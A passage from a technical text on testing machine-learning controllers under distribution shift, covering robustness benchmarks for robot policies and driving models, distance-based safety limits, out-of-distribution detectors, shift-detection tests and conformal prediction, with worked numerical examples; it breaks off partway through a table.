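Lohn then tested the common claim that trained models are "brittle", meaning that they work well within some limits and break down just outside them. He degraded 1,000 random ImageNet images in ten ways, at ten strengths each. He used three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch that hid part of the image, and many small patches that hid about the same area. He ran the degraded images through five networks without retraining the networks.

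Accuracy mostly declined gradually. With Gaussian blur, it fell roughly linearly and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area, which matters for a vehicle in falling snow. The two VGG networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, while Inception was robust to noise but performed badly when brightness changed.

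How gradual a decline looks depends partly on the scale. Lohn chose the maximum strengths by eye, so that most images remained recognisable to a person. Two kinds of noise harmed the networks much more than they harmed people, so he tested those over a milder range. Their curves would have been steeper on the same scale as the others.

The experiment has other limits. All five networks were several years old in 2020, the damage was synthetic, and Lohn did not measure human performance on the same images. He did quote a human comparison for speech. A recognition system made slightly fewer errors than people on clear recordings of read text (5.2 against 5.8 per cent of words) but many more in real background noise (21.6 against 11.8 per cent). *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) provides a human baseline for images by grading distortions by their effect on human accuracy. On such a scale,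 a distortion that alters many pixels but doesn't make people less accurate counts as mild.

The most important limit is that the networks only classified images. A controller makes many decisions in a row, so a gradual decline in accuracy per decision can cause a steep decline in task success. Suppose a task takes 300 decisions and any error makes it fail. A controller that is 99.99 per cent accurate per decision completes 97 per cent of its tasks, while one that is 99 per cent accurate completes only 5 per cent. Real controllers can recover from many errors, but tests of robot policies have since found drops almost this large.

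### From test results to an expected failure rate

Lohn suggested that certifiers grade situations from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution, estimate how often each grade will occur, and set a required level of performance for each. A developer can turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose the axes of shift from the operational design domain (ODD), such as light, road surface or dirt on the camera.
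2. Divide each axis into levels.
3. Run the controller at each level $k$ and measure its failure rate, $r_k$.
4. Estimate the share of operation, $p_k$, that will take place at each level.
5. Add up the products:

$$R_Q(f) \approx \sum_k p_k r_k$$

For the delivery vehicle, take dirt on the camera lens, with invented figures:

| Part of the view that dirt hides | Share of operation, $p_k$ | Failure rate, $r_k$ | Contribution, $p_k r_k$ | Share of all failures |
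|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% | 32.7% |
| 1–5% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.040% | 14.5% |
| 5–20% | 1.9% | 5% | 0.095% | 34.5% |
| Over 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% | 18.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.275% | |

The dirtiest level accounts for one run in a thousand but 18 per cent of the failures. The two dirtiest levels together account for more than half of the failures. Testing only with clean lenses would have given a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, just over a third of the true rate. Developers can also use the table to decide what to fix. If they made the vehicle stop safely whenever dirt hid more than a fifth of its view, the overall failure rate would fall to 0.225 per cent.

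The dirtiest level accounts for 0.1 per cent of runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about one. A deliberate test can include 100, enough to estimate that level's failure rate to within about ten percentage points. Because the level is so rare, that error adds only about 0.01 points of uncertainty to the overall failure rate.

The shares are harder to estimate. Suppose the developers inspect 10,000 independent runs and find ten at the dirtiest level. The true share could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, which would put the total between 0.25 and 0.32 per cent. If the vehicle then moves to a muddier town where the share is 0.3 per cent, the total rises to about 0.37 per cent, even though the controller has not changed. The developers can reuse the measured failure rates there as long as the mud affects the camera in the same way, but they need to estimate the shares again.

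The developers can estimate the shares only if they choose levels they can recognise in service, such as how much of a lens is dirty. A level defined as "scenes on which most models fail" may be useful for comparing models, but the developers can't measure it in service.

### Ways to create a shift

Developers can create a shift in four main ways, and each leaves something out:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
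|---|---|---|
| Corrupt existing recordings | Cheap, with an exact strength and a known right answer | Changes the sensor data but not how people or vehicles behave |
| Split real recordings so that one kind of scene appears only in the test | Uses real scenes and real behaviour | Can only use conditions that someone has recorded |
| Build the scene in a simulator | Can include dangerous events and lets the controller's actions have consequences | Differs from the real world in unknown ways |
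| Run trials on a track or street | Uses the real vehicle, sensors and weather | Slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe |

A developer could darken a daytime recording to imitate night, but the result would lack headlight glare, and the people in it would still walk as they do during the day.

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the second method. They sorted about 45,000 recorded scenes from a Waymo dataset along three axes. For each axis, they trained models to predict where road users would go next, using most of the data and keeping one end of the axis, or the most distinctive group of scenes, for testing. The table gives the average change between familiar and held-out scenes for four established models and one simple baseline. A predicted path counts as a "collision" if it came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

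| Scenes kept for testing | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest score for hidden danger | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The dangerous scenes increased the position error least but the collision rate most, so a team that measured only position error would have ranked them as the least serious shift. Collisions probably fell in the second row partly because removing road users left fewer to hit.

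Relative declines in performance can also mislead. On the dangerous scenes, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45 per cent, from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent, and Wayformer's rose by 27 per cent, from 5.2 to 6.6 per cent. AutoBot remained the safer of the two by this measure, despite its larger relative increase.

Held-out scenes may be harder than the others, which would raise errors even for a model trained on similar scenes. The road-layout test offers some evidence against this explanation. On the held-out roads, position error fell by 5 per cent for the baseline model, which does not use a map, while the errors of the four models that use maps rose by 8 to 37 per cent. These roads were mostly long and straight, so the likely cause is unfamiliar maps rather than difficult driving. There is no such check for the dangerous scenes. Poh and colleagues' method, which scores two versions of a model on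 identical scenes, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

These tests measure prediction, not control. Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that their three axes don't cover every shift a vehicle may encounter, and that such driving datasets usually lack data on weather and time of day.

### Perturbation tests of robot policies

Some of the most systematic shift tests of complete controllers use simulated robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things in the LIBERO tasks: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. It ran closed-loop tests on ten policies that choose an arm's movements from camera images and a written instruction.

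Four of the policies had nearly equal success rates on the original tasks:

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

No policy performs best under every type of shift. UniVLA performs best with a new starting pose and worst with a moved camera, so the right choice depends on which change the robot will encounter more often. OpenVLA-OFT_w lacks the wrist camera that OpenVLA-OFT has. The wrist camera moves with the arm and seems to make the policy much less dependent on the position of the other camera.

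Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call "modest" were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Problems are predictable when a camera is 60 degrees from its intended position. An average over such a range is a poor guide to how a controller would perform if its camera mounting slipped by two degrees, so a safety test needs separate results for each level of shift.

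A policy can also score well under a shift because it largely ignores the input that changed. Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 15.6 points, but the policy was making little use of them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well when the researchers deleted the instructions altogether. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce in place of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

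A shift test needs both changes that leave the correct action the same, such as a new background, and changes that alter it, such as a new instruction. If a test only checked whether behaviour stayed the same, a delivery vehicle that behaved identically at red and green lights would pass.

The researchers also combined changes two at a time, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

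$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11})^2}$$

The measure of interaction is zero if each change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 96 per cent of attempts normally, 60 per cent with a moved camera and 80 per cent with noise. Without interaction, it would succeed in $0.60 \times 0.80 / 0.96 = 50$ per cent with both. The results for OpenVLA-OFT, the only policy in this test, were consistently below zero, so it did worse under combined changes than its results under single changes would predict. A developer who tests darkness and rain separately and multiplies the results may likewise overestimate performance on rainy nights.

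Training on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with changed scenes improved a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. After such training, the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar conditions, because the same software generated the training and test scenes. To test the controller under a real shift, the developers would have to leave at least one kind of change out of training.

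Policies have improved since 2025. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that plans movements relative to what the robot observes rather than to fixed coordinates in the room. Its success rate with a new starting pose is 66.0 per cent, compared with 46.2 for the best of the original ten. The policy in *RoboSeed* succeeded in 80.03 per cent of the changed tasks without training on them, but it still failed six times as often as on the ordinary tasks. The 80 per cent is also an average over the benchmark's mix of changes, which may differ from the mix in any particular kitchen.

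### Distances as safety limits

Testing every level of shift takes time, so some researchers look for a single measure of distance between new inputs and the training data, with a limit beyond which the controller should stop or hand over control.

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They made every pixel darker or brighter by up to 120 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared the networks' steering with that of a conventional controller. In the case they plot, a network could barely follow the road when the pixels were 80 steps brighter and had effectively stopped steering at 120. They considered shifts of up to 40 steps in either direction safe.

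They then translated this limit into three distances between images. The simplest is the overlap between two brightness histograms, which count how many pixels have each value. An overlap of 1 means the counts are identical. Sikar and Garcez propose accepting the network's output only if the overlap with a random training image exceeds 0.40. (The equivalent limits for the other two measures are a relative entropy below 0.60 and a Bhattacharyya distance below 0.30.)

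In their published results for 20 pairs of images, all 40 images with a shift of 80 steps fall below 0.40, so the rule would correctly reject them. But 14 of the 40 images with a shift of 40 steps, a shift the researchers consider safe, also fall below 0.40. The rule would interrupt the car in about a third of these cases, partly because two ordinary images from the same track can differ a good deal.

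A histogram also discards the position of every pixel. Flipping an image of a left-hand bend horizontally produces a right-hand bend with the same histogram, so the distance between the two images is zero even though the correct steering angle has reversed. The measure can therefore help detect changes in brightness, but not changes in the shape of the road.

In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) applied this distance to a learned traffic-light controller. They trained the controller in a simulation of one junction in Orem, Utah, on traffic from 7 to 8 a.m., then tested it at other times of the same day. The distance compares how vehicles were divided among eight groups of movements, such as left turns from one direction. Travel time includes any wait to enter the simulated road.

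| Time | Distance from training traffic | Vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 a.m. | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 a.m. | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 p.m. | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 p.m. | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

The last two rows have almost the same distance, but the travel time doubles. The distance does not account for the number of vehicles, which also differed between the periods. To separate the two effects, Tonguz and Taschin simulated 91 combinations of traffic pattern and volume. On average, travel times rose by 42 per cent when the distance increased by 0.02, and by 76 per cent when volume increased by 500 vehicles an hour. They suggest that a transport department could retire the controller when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

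The limit of 0.04 would need more work before anyone used it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is normally the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but Tonguz and Taschin's formula for traffic takes the largest difference in any one group's share. If four neighbouring groups each gain two percentage points and the other four each lose two, their formula gives 0.02 and the usual one gives 0.08. The controller would therefore keep running under their formula but be retired under the usual one. The limit also comes from only one junction and one training hour.

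A more basic problem with any such limit is that unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) finds that robot policies can succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones. A distance is useful for safety only after tests have shown how failures increase with it for that controller and that kind of shift. Lohn adds that detecting an unfamiliar input provides limited help if a vehicle has no safe way to stop.

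### Replayed recordings and simulated streets

Sikar and Garcez measured steering errors on recorded frames, and they note that the network's steering could not change the next frame. The average error in such an open-loop test may not distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Suppose two networks both err by half a degree on average, one alternately to the left and right and the other always to the right. On a car with 2.5 metres between its axles, the first network's errors would nearly cancel, while the second's would carry the car about 70 centimetres to the right within 20 metres if the network did not correct the drift. A shift such as low sun from one side could plausibly turn the first kind of error into the second without changing their average size.

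An open-loop score can also be too harsh. If the recorded driver slowly passed a parked van and the controller would have waited behind it, a replay counts the wait as an error even though both actions are safe.

Closed-loop tests avoid these problems, but under dangerous conditions they usually require a simulator, and a simulator has its own distribution. In the traffic-light study, Tonguz and Taschin had real hourly vehicle counts but not arrival times, so they spread the departures at random over each hour. Real traffic often arrives in bunches released by the previous lights. A controller that does well with traffic spread this way may do worse with bunches, and no test in that simulator would reveal it.

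Navarro and colleagues point out that when simulated road users behave implausibly, a model's poor results may reflect a flaw in the simulation rather than in the model. For example, if a simulated pedestrian accelerates faster than any person can, the resulting collisions don't require a change to the model.

Developers can check a simulator by running matched trials. Suppose they stage 200 encounters on a test track, reproduce each in the simulator, and find ten failures in both. The failure rates agree, but the developers should also check whether the same encounters failed. If only one encounter failed in both, the simulator is hardly better than chance at predicting failures, since two random sets of ten out of 200 would share at least one about 40 per cent of the time. Good agreement on wet and dry tarmac would not establish that the simulator models ice accurately.

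### Does ordinary accuracy already predict the result?

Deliberate shift tests may be unnecessary if models that do better on familiar data reliably do better on unfamiliar data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide strong evidence for this pattern in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy under a shift. The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old and new kinds of model lay on the same line, and more training data from the same source moved a model along that line.

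The line appears when both axes use the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100 per cent. ($\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.) Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. There are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs in each are normally distributed around $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, so its accuracy is

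$$\text{acc}_P = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Now let a shift replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and replace $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

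With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is nearly zero, leaving a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

Even a perfect line is not reassuring for safety. With a slope of 0.7, an error rate of 5 per cent becomes 12.5 per cent under the shift, and 1 per cent becomes 5.2 per cent. An error rate of one in a million becomes about one in 2,300, though this figure is only an illustration because it extrapolates far beyond the accuracies that Miller and colleagues measured. A better model is still better after the shift, but its error rate rises by a larger factor the closer it was to the reliability that safety standards require.

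The pattern has exceptions, and Miller and colleagues found several of them. In a test on tissue samples from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar samples scored from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. When they added plain random noise to small photographs, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, as their theory predicts.

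Later work adds further exceptions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies changes in the link between a record's source and its label, for instance when one hospital supplies most of the positive cases in training but not in use. Across five training runs, accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but the size of the shift predicted it well. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of this kind in models trained on uncurated numerical representations of text. It also warns that accuracy may be too insensitive a measure when a shift changes how common each class is.

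For controllers, the robot-arm results support a weaker version of the pattern. A straight line fitted to Fei and colleagues' ten policies, on ordinary percentage scales, explains about 71 per cent of the variation in overall success under change, but only about 24 per cent with a moved camera and about the same with a new starting pose. Several of the ten policies are versions of one model, so these figures rest on fewer than ten independent cases. Some rankings also clearly reverse. For example, π0 succeeds more often than its relative π0-fast on the original tasks (94.2 against 85.5 per cent) but less often on the changed ones (53.6 against 61.6 per cent).

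The theory gives a reason to expect less regularity in control, because it requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Snowfall doesn't depend on the model, but a controller's own errors help determine what it senses next, so part of the shift depends on the model even without an adversary.

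The line also can't replace shift tests, because nobody knows its slope until they have tested several models under the shift. Once a team has done that and found a good fit, it can use the line to screen new versions without testing each one under the shift. The version the team deploys still needs its own shift test, in case it is one of the exceptions.

### Shifts that nobody lists

A shift test covers only the shifts that someone thought of, and Lohn accepts that designers cannot fully envision the circumstances in which people will use a trained system. This is a serious limitation, but many known failures could have been anticipated without much imagination. Waymo's recalls concerned school buses, flooded roads, construction zones and police hand signals, all of which appear in ordinary guidance for human drivers. The public recall notices do not show whether Waymo had tested for these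 conditions, but a careful list of shifts could have included them all.

The developers can also estimate how much their list leaves out. Suppose they review 10,000 randomly chosen delivery trips and write down the most unusual condition in each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind of condition on the next trip is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If 40 kinds appear once each, the chance is about 0.4 per cent.

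If the vehicle's total failure rate in listed conditions is 0.275 per cent, as in the lens example, and nothing is known about the unlisted ones, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.67 per cent. The unlisted conditions could cause more failures than all the listed ones together. The estimate assumes that the town stays much the same and that reviewers notice what is unusual, so it would not account for a new type of scooter that arrives next year. It still gives the developers a basis for choosing between refining existing tests and looking for new conditions. Halving the failure rate at the dirtiest lens level would lower the upper figure by 0.025 percentage points, while finding and testing half of the unlisted conditions could lower it by up to 0.2.

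## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

The delivery vehicle will eventually meet a condition that isn't on the developers' list of shifts, however long that list is. The test results support claims only about the operational design domain (ODD), so the operator needs a way to know when the vehicle has left it.

Some limits are easy to check. The system can use a clock to enforce a daylight-only rule and a map to keep the vehicle inside the town. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining an aviation ODD through explicit data parameters, whereas developers of road vehicles usually define theirs through scenarios. If a sensor measures a parameter, a few lines of conventional code can compare the reading with the limit.

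No sensor measures whether the road contains something that was absent from the detector's training data. Checking the ODD's limits also misses conditions inside the ODD that the model has not learned, such as a rare European traffic sign. Developers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

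### Scoring a single input

The cheapest score comes from the model itself. A classifier computes a number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector raises an alarm if the highest softmax probability is below a threshold such as 0.7. Suppose the network gives an image scores $z_j$ of 5 for "pedestrian", 1 for "litter bin" and 0 for "background", which softmax converts to a probability of 0.976 for "pedestrian". If an image of a goat scores −5, −9 and −10, the differences between the scores are the same, so "pedestrian" again gets a probability of 0.976 and the detector raises no alarm. The energy score, $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, also depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. It is about −5 for the first image and +5 for the goat, and a higher value means a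 less familiar input.

The energy score also fails if the network gives the goat a high number for "pedestrian". Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five such scores in which none was best for every model and dataset, although the highest softmax probability did best overall.

A second approach measures how far an input is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so developers use the network's features, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. They run the training images through the network and calculate the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features $v$, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class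 is

$$d(v) = \min_k \sqrt{(v - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_k)}$$

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image that is 2 above the mean on both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean. An image that is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9. Both images have a Euclidean distance of 2.8, but the second is far more unusual because it breaks the correlation in the training data.

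The formula works best when each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cluster. The network must also have learned features that distinguish the new object from the old ones. According to the National Academies, novelty detection succeeds only under this condition, which requires enough variety in the training data. For example, if a network has learned to recognise pedestrians by their upright shape, a shop mannequin may be very close to the pedestrian cluster.

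Developers can also train several networks with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. This puts underspecification to use, since networks with the same held-out score often differ on unfamiliar data. With $M$ networks, where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar{p}$ the average prediction and $H$ the entropy (a measure of uncertainty in bits), a common measure of disagreement is

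$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If four networks all give a 50 per cent probability of a pedestrian, $I$ is 0 because their outputs are the same, even though the image is ambiguous. If two give 99 per cent and two give 1 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent but $I$ is 0.92, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all four learned the zebra-crossing shortcut, they will all miss a pedestrian where there is no crossing, and $I$ will be low. Hodge and colleagues consider the usual approximations of this kind inadequate for most safety-critical systems in operation, though useful for verification and for functions with low safety integrity levels.

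The last common method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild them well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. But some images are easier to rebuild than others. A street in thick fog is mostly smooth grey and may produce a small error, while an ordinary tree in full leaf produces a large one. Hodge and colleagues report that detection based on this error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance for the compressed numbers improves it.

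### Why most alarms can be false

Whichever score they use, developers have to choose a threshold. Suppose they set it so that the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. If 0.1 per cent of inputs are truly unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

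$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent. A detector that checks one image a second would produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many would slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

The 9 per cent figure depends on where the vehicle operates as well as on the detector. In a town where 10 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the original town, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

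Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from 9 to 90 per cent if it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's. The errors are rarely independent, because an input that confuses one detector, such as a puddle reflecting a shop sign, is likely to confuse the other.

### Detecting a changed stream

A single unusual image can be a rare event in an unchanged environment. Detecting a shift in the distribution requires many inputs, and some shifts can't be seen in any single input. For example, if the share of night trips rises from 5 to 40 per cent, each night image may still look like others in the training data. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to cover both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and gradual ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot.

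A two-sample test compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set and estimates how likely so large a difference would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of doing this on small images of digits and everyday objects. The best method ran every image through an ordinary classifier, then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the reference and recent probabilities for each class. With ten classes, it raised an alarm if any test was significant at 0.5 per cent, which is the usual 5 per cent divided by ten to allow for the number of tests.

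Across many artificial shifts, this method detected an average of 47 per cent from 100 new images and 79 per cent from 10,000. It detected 54 per cent of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. The method can miss a shift completely if the images change without changing the classifier's outputs.

Many of the shifts that such a test detects are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes were drawn at a slightly different slant, but this did not hurt the classifier's performance. To separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, they trained a second classifier to tell old images from new, then checked the original model's answers on the images it most confidently identified as new. Someone must label those images,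 but there are far fewer of them than in the whole window.

Running such a test repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, an operator who tests a new window every day at the 5 per cent level has a 51 per cent chance of at least one alarm within two weeks. Rabanser and colleagues left detection on a continuous stream for future work.

### An aircraft taxiing into the night

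Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed a detector for that situation. It turns shift detection into a guessing game, in which a small network sees two images and has to pick the more recent one:

1. Hold back a random part of the old images, and train the network on pairs from the rest.
2. When a new image arrives, pair it with a held-back one, shuffle the two, and let the network guess.
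3. Update a running score according to whether the guess was right.
4. Add the new image to the recent ones, train the network a little more, and return to step 2.

If nothing has changed, no network can be right more than half the time on average. This assumes the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new images is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

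The score starts at 1. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, it is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

Each right guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, so without a shift the score is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Doob's inequality implies that such a score, starting at 1, has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, so Luo and colleagues raise an alert at 100. The 1 per cent limit applies to the whole period of monitoring, whereas the single-input detector in the earlier example had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on every image.

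They tested the method in a flight simulator, using images from a camera on the outside of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They took one random image from each of 1,000 simulated runs. The 639 images from runs between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. served as old data, and the 361 from evening runs arrived in order as the light faded. For comparison, they used two versions of the conformal martingale, an existing method that builds a similar score from the distance between each new image and its nearest neighbour among the old ones. One version measured distance between the images themselves and the other between features from a trained network. In a separate set of runs, an aircraft steered by a network trained on morning images consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 p.m.

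| Method | Average runs before the alert | Trials with no alert | Average time of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 of 100 | 5:12 p.m. |
| Conformal martingale, features | 37.4 | 1 of 100 | 5:30 p.m. |
| Conformal martingale, images | 161.2 | 34 of 100 | 7:25 p.m. |

The new method gave 68 minutes' warning and the feature-based version gave 50, while the third alert came 65 minutes too late. In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction gave two false alerts, within the 1 per cent limit. In all 100 trials where a camera had been knocked askew, it detected the change, after about 22 runs on average.

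A perfect guesser needs 13 right answers in a row to reach 100, so an average of 14.5 means the network was hardly ever wrong. A subtler shift would be harder to detect, because the score tends to grow only if more than 62 per cent of the guesses are right. A shift that allows 60 per cent could go unnoticed indefinitely unless further training improves the guesses. The 68 minutes also depend on traffic, which was about 72 runs an hour on the simulated runway. With eight an hour, the minimum of 13 runs would take until about 6:37 p.m., after the failures had begun.

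The method uses one image per run because images from the same run resemble one another, and using several would count much the same evidence more than once. It therefore cannot help with a sudden obstacle. Luo and colleagues present it as a guide to decisions between runs, such as whether to keep flying or to improve the software. A large fleet helps because every vehicle adds runs.

The method was also tested on a real robot that floats on a granite table and practises docking with a target. After each docking, a little more of the target was covered with white strips. The method gave an alert at the 21st docking, and the robot first failed at the 30th. Neither comparison method had given an alert by then. This was a single sequence, so it shows that the method can work outside a simulator but not how often it will.

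### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

The conformal martingale is named after conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of answers, such as "pedestrian or litter bin", instead of one. Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability to guarantee how often the set includes the right answer. The National Academies describe a version with a 99 per cent guarantee.

To build such sets, developers take $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each one they calculate a score $s(x, y)$, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. They sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the limit $\hat{q}$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is within the limit:

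$$C(x) = \{y : s(x, y) \le \hat{q}\}, \qquad \Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is the 990th smallest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99 per cent chance of being among the lowest 990. This guarantee holds for any model, but the prediction sets are larger when the model is poor.

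A planner can use the sets directly, by slowing down whenever "pedestrian" is among the possible answers. But the 99 per cent is an average. Suppose 95 per cent of the examples come from the day and 5 per cent from the night, and the sets contain the right answer 99.5 per cent of the time by day and 89.5 per cent by night. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.995 + 0.05 \times 0.895 = 0.99$$

When 40 per cent of operation moves to the night, new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the examples, and coverage falls to

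$$0.60 \times 0.995 + 0.40 \times 0.895 = 0.955$$

The sets now leave out the right answer 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. This may not be visible from the sets themselves, because a network that wrongly gives "litter bin" a probability of 0.99 produces a small set that doesn't include the pedestrian.

The developers can restore 99 per cent at night by calculating a separate limit from night examples alone. This works only for conditions they can recognise and have recorded, so it does not help with the first snowfall. For some tasks, a vehicle can also recalibrate as it drives. The National Academies note that the true paths of cars and pedestrians become known a few seconds after a model predicts them, so software can widen its predictions when too many prove wrong. This correction comes after the errors, and it cannot account for pedestrians the detector missed, because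 there is no prediction to check.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Even an OOD detector that made no errors would be an imperfect safety monitor, partly because a system can work safely on unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". In the taxiing aircraft example, the images were detectably unfamiliar at 5:12 p.m., but the steering still worked for more than an hour. An operator who grounded the aircraft at each alert would therefore lose an hour of safe operation every evening.

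Systems can also fail on familiar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that the best image classifier on ImageNet was right about 91 per cent of the time on test images that researchers assume come from the training distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has no basis for flagging the remaining 9 per cent. It would also miss errors caused by a town changing its speed limit without changing its streets, because the streets would still look familiar.

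Take 10,000 images, with invented figures:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,801 | 99 |
| Unfamiliar image | 70 | 30 |

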